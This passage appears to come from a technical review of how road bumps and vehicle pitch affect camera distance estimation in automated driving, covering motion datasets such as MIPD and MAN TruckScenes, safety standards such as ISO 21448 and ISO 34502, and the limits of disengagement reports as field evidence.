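These classes are not a measure of heave. The paper gives about 100 micrometres (0.1 mm) for a speed bump, but the car body rose 350 times as much in the bump test by Wei and colleagues. At an amplitude of 100 micrometres, the body would have to shake at about 30 Hz to produce the 3.5 m/s² seen in the Coventry drives. Unless the units are wrong, the values probably describe fast shaking, with the slow sway filtered out. The inertial sensor may be a better source for the car's pitch.

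*MIPD* also reports no accuracy for each vibration class, so it has no measured loss to support its claim that strong vibration harms detection. The closest experiment used 2,300 afternoon frames and the SFD detector, which combines camera and laser data. Adding the light and vibration readings as inputs raised 3D AP at an IoU threshold of 0.7 from 51.51 to 55.60 for easy cars, from 38.13 to 41.14 for moderate ones and from 37.47 to 41.26 for hard ones.

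The experiment added both readings at the same time, so the whole gain could come from the light reading. The vibration reading could also have helped by indicating whether the car was on the campus, which has more speed bumps and a different mix of traffic. If the afternoon frames had the usual share of class III vibration, only about 60 to 120 of them were in that class.

The printed results are also inconsistent. The text gives gains of 4.09, 3.01 and 3.79 points for bird's-eye AP at a threshold of 0.5, but these match the gains for 3D AP at 0.7. Without the extra inputs, 3D AP for easy cars is 51.06 at the 0.5 threshold and 51.51 at the stricter 0.7 threshold. The same boxes can't score worse at a looser threshold, so differences of about a point in this table are weak evidence. A more useful analysis would compare frames on a bump with frames from the same sequence a few seconds earlier.

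*MAN TruckScenes* (Fent, Kuttenreich and colleagues, 2024) offers better motion data for trucks. The dataset has 747 scenes of about 20 seconds each. Inertial sensors on the chassis and the cab record angles and turning rates 100 times a second, so researchers can calculate how the cab moves relative to the chassis. The clocks differ by no more than 100 microseconds, a difference that causes an error of only 0.003 degrees even at the highest pitch rate in the Coventry drives.

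The truck's four cameras record ten frames a second, but only two of every ten frames are labelled. That is too few to follow a single sway in detail, although thousands of labelled frames could show whether distance errors grow with cab pitch. The scene tags cover conditions such as weather, area and lighting but apparently not road roughness, so researchers would have to use the motion data to find bumps.

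*Mind the Hitch* (2026) also places motion sensors on a truck's tractor and trailer in 87 simulated scenes, but it studies the angle between them in turns, so it helps little with vertical motion. For *In-vehicle snesors, IMU, and Unsprung Mass vertical velocities measurements dataset*, Šabanovič, Kojis and colleagues recorded the vertical speed of the wheels on a car with semi-active suspension. Their data are intended for virtual sensors, which estimate one quantity from measurements of others, but could also help check a simulated suspension.

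### Bumps in safety standards

ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, while ISO 26262 covers those caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems. Under ISO 21448, a bump can be a triggering condition, a circumstance that exposes a weakness in the system and leads to dangerous behaviour. For example, if the software calculates distance from a fixed camera angle, a bump that changes the angle can make it overestimate a gap, so the car brakes late even though every part is working as designed.

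A developer can reduce the risk by correcting for pitch, slowing the car before bumps or excluding some roads from automated driving. The safety case then needs evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. A large bump by day is an obvious test, but the effect of the same bump at night with a loaded boot is harder to foresee, which is a reason to test combinations of conditions.

ISO 34502 provides a framework of test scenarios for such hazards. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association shows in detail how such a framework can cover body motion. It divides disturbances into those that affect perception, those caused by traffic and those that affect vehicle control, and it includes loading, suspension behaviour and body motion among the causes of perception disturbances. Its camera tables list driving over a bump as a single vibration and list periodic vibration separately, for which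 tyre chains seem to be the example. They also include changes of posture caused by poor maintenance, which supports testing worn dampers.

A bump is also classed as a vehicle-dynamics disturbance, because an uneven road can make a car hard to control. That category is defined on the assumption that perception is working normally, so a car could pass a pothole test by staying in its lane even if its camera misjudged every distance. The safety case therefore needs a separate perception test on the same pothole.

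The framework links each cause to the ways in which perception can fail, including motion blur, orientation errors and lost tracks. A tester can substitute one cause for another with the same failure mechanism, provided that the substitute is severe enough. Pitch needs care because a loaded boot and a bump both give the camera the wrong angle, but only the bump makes the image jump between frames. The separate entries for blur and tracking should prevent a tester from treating the boot and the bump as interchangeable, if the tester uses those entries.

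Tests need to combine disturbances when one makes another worse. Darkness worsens the effect of bumps because the camera uses a longer exposure, so the same pitch rate causes more blur. The framework's worked camera examples, however, cover hidden objects, low contrast and overexposure, and its example for vehicle orientation is for radar.

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association judges safety by whether the whole vehicle, even when its perception is disturbed, avoids collisions at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. A camera error on a bump can therefore be acceptable if radar prevents the car from acting on it. Testing the camera separately is still worthwhile because it shows how much the car depends on the radar.

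ISO 16750-3 covers mechanical loads on vehicle electronics, and its vibration tests check that a device keeps working and does not break. A camera can pass if its housing, connections and video signal survive. The tests do not require comparing distances estimated from its images with the true distances. A slow pitch of 2 degrees puts little strain on the hardware but can cause a large error in a distance estimate.

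### Evidence from the field

The autopilot disengagements that prompted the Coventry work are a reason to investigate cameras, but they are weak evidence that cameras misjudge distances on bumps. In the abstract of their conference paper, Weber and Kanarachos do not report how many disengagements occurred or which part of the system failed. A bump can also disturb steering or, as Applied Intuition points out, add noise to the motion data that a vehicle uses to locate itself.

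Disengagement reports, recalls and crash investigations can identify a camera error caused by suspension motion only if the records are detailed enough. Investigators would need synchronized recordings of the images, the car's pitch and the estimated distances for a few seconds around the event. Without the pitch, late braking caused by a camera error on a bump could look unexplained, so a report that does not mention camera angle is weak evidence that the angle was right.

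Companies with cars on the road could look for the problem before a crash occurs. Whenever a motion sensor detects a bump, the car could save the camera's and the radar's estimates of the distance to the vehicle ahead. Data from a few thousand bumps would show how often the two estimates disagree, at which speeds and for how long.
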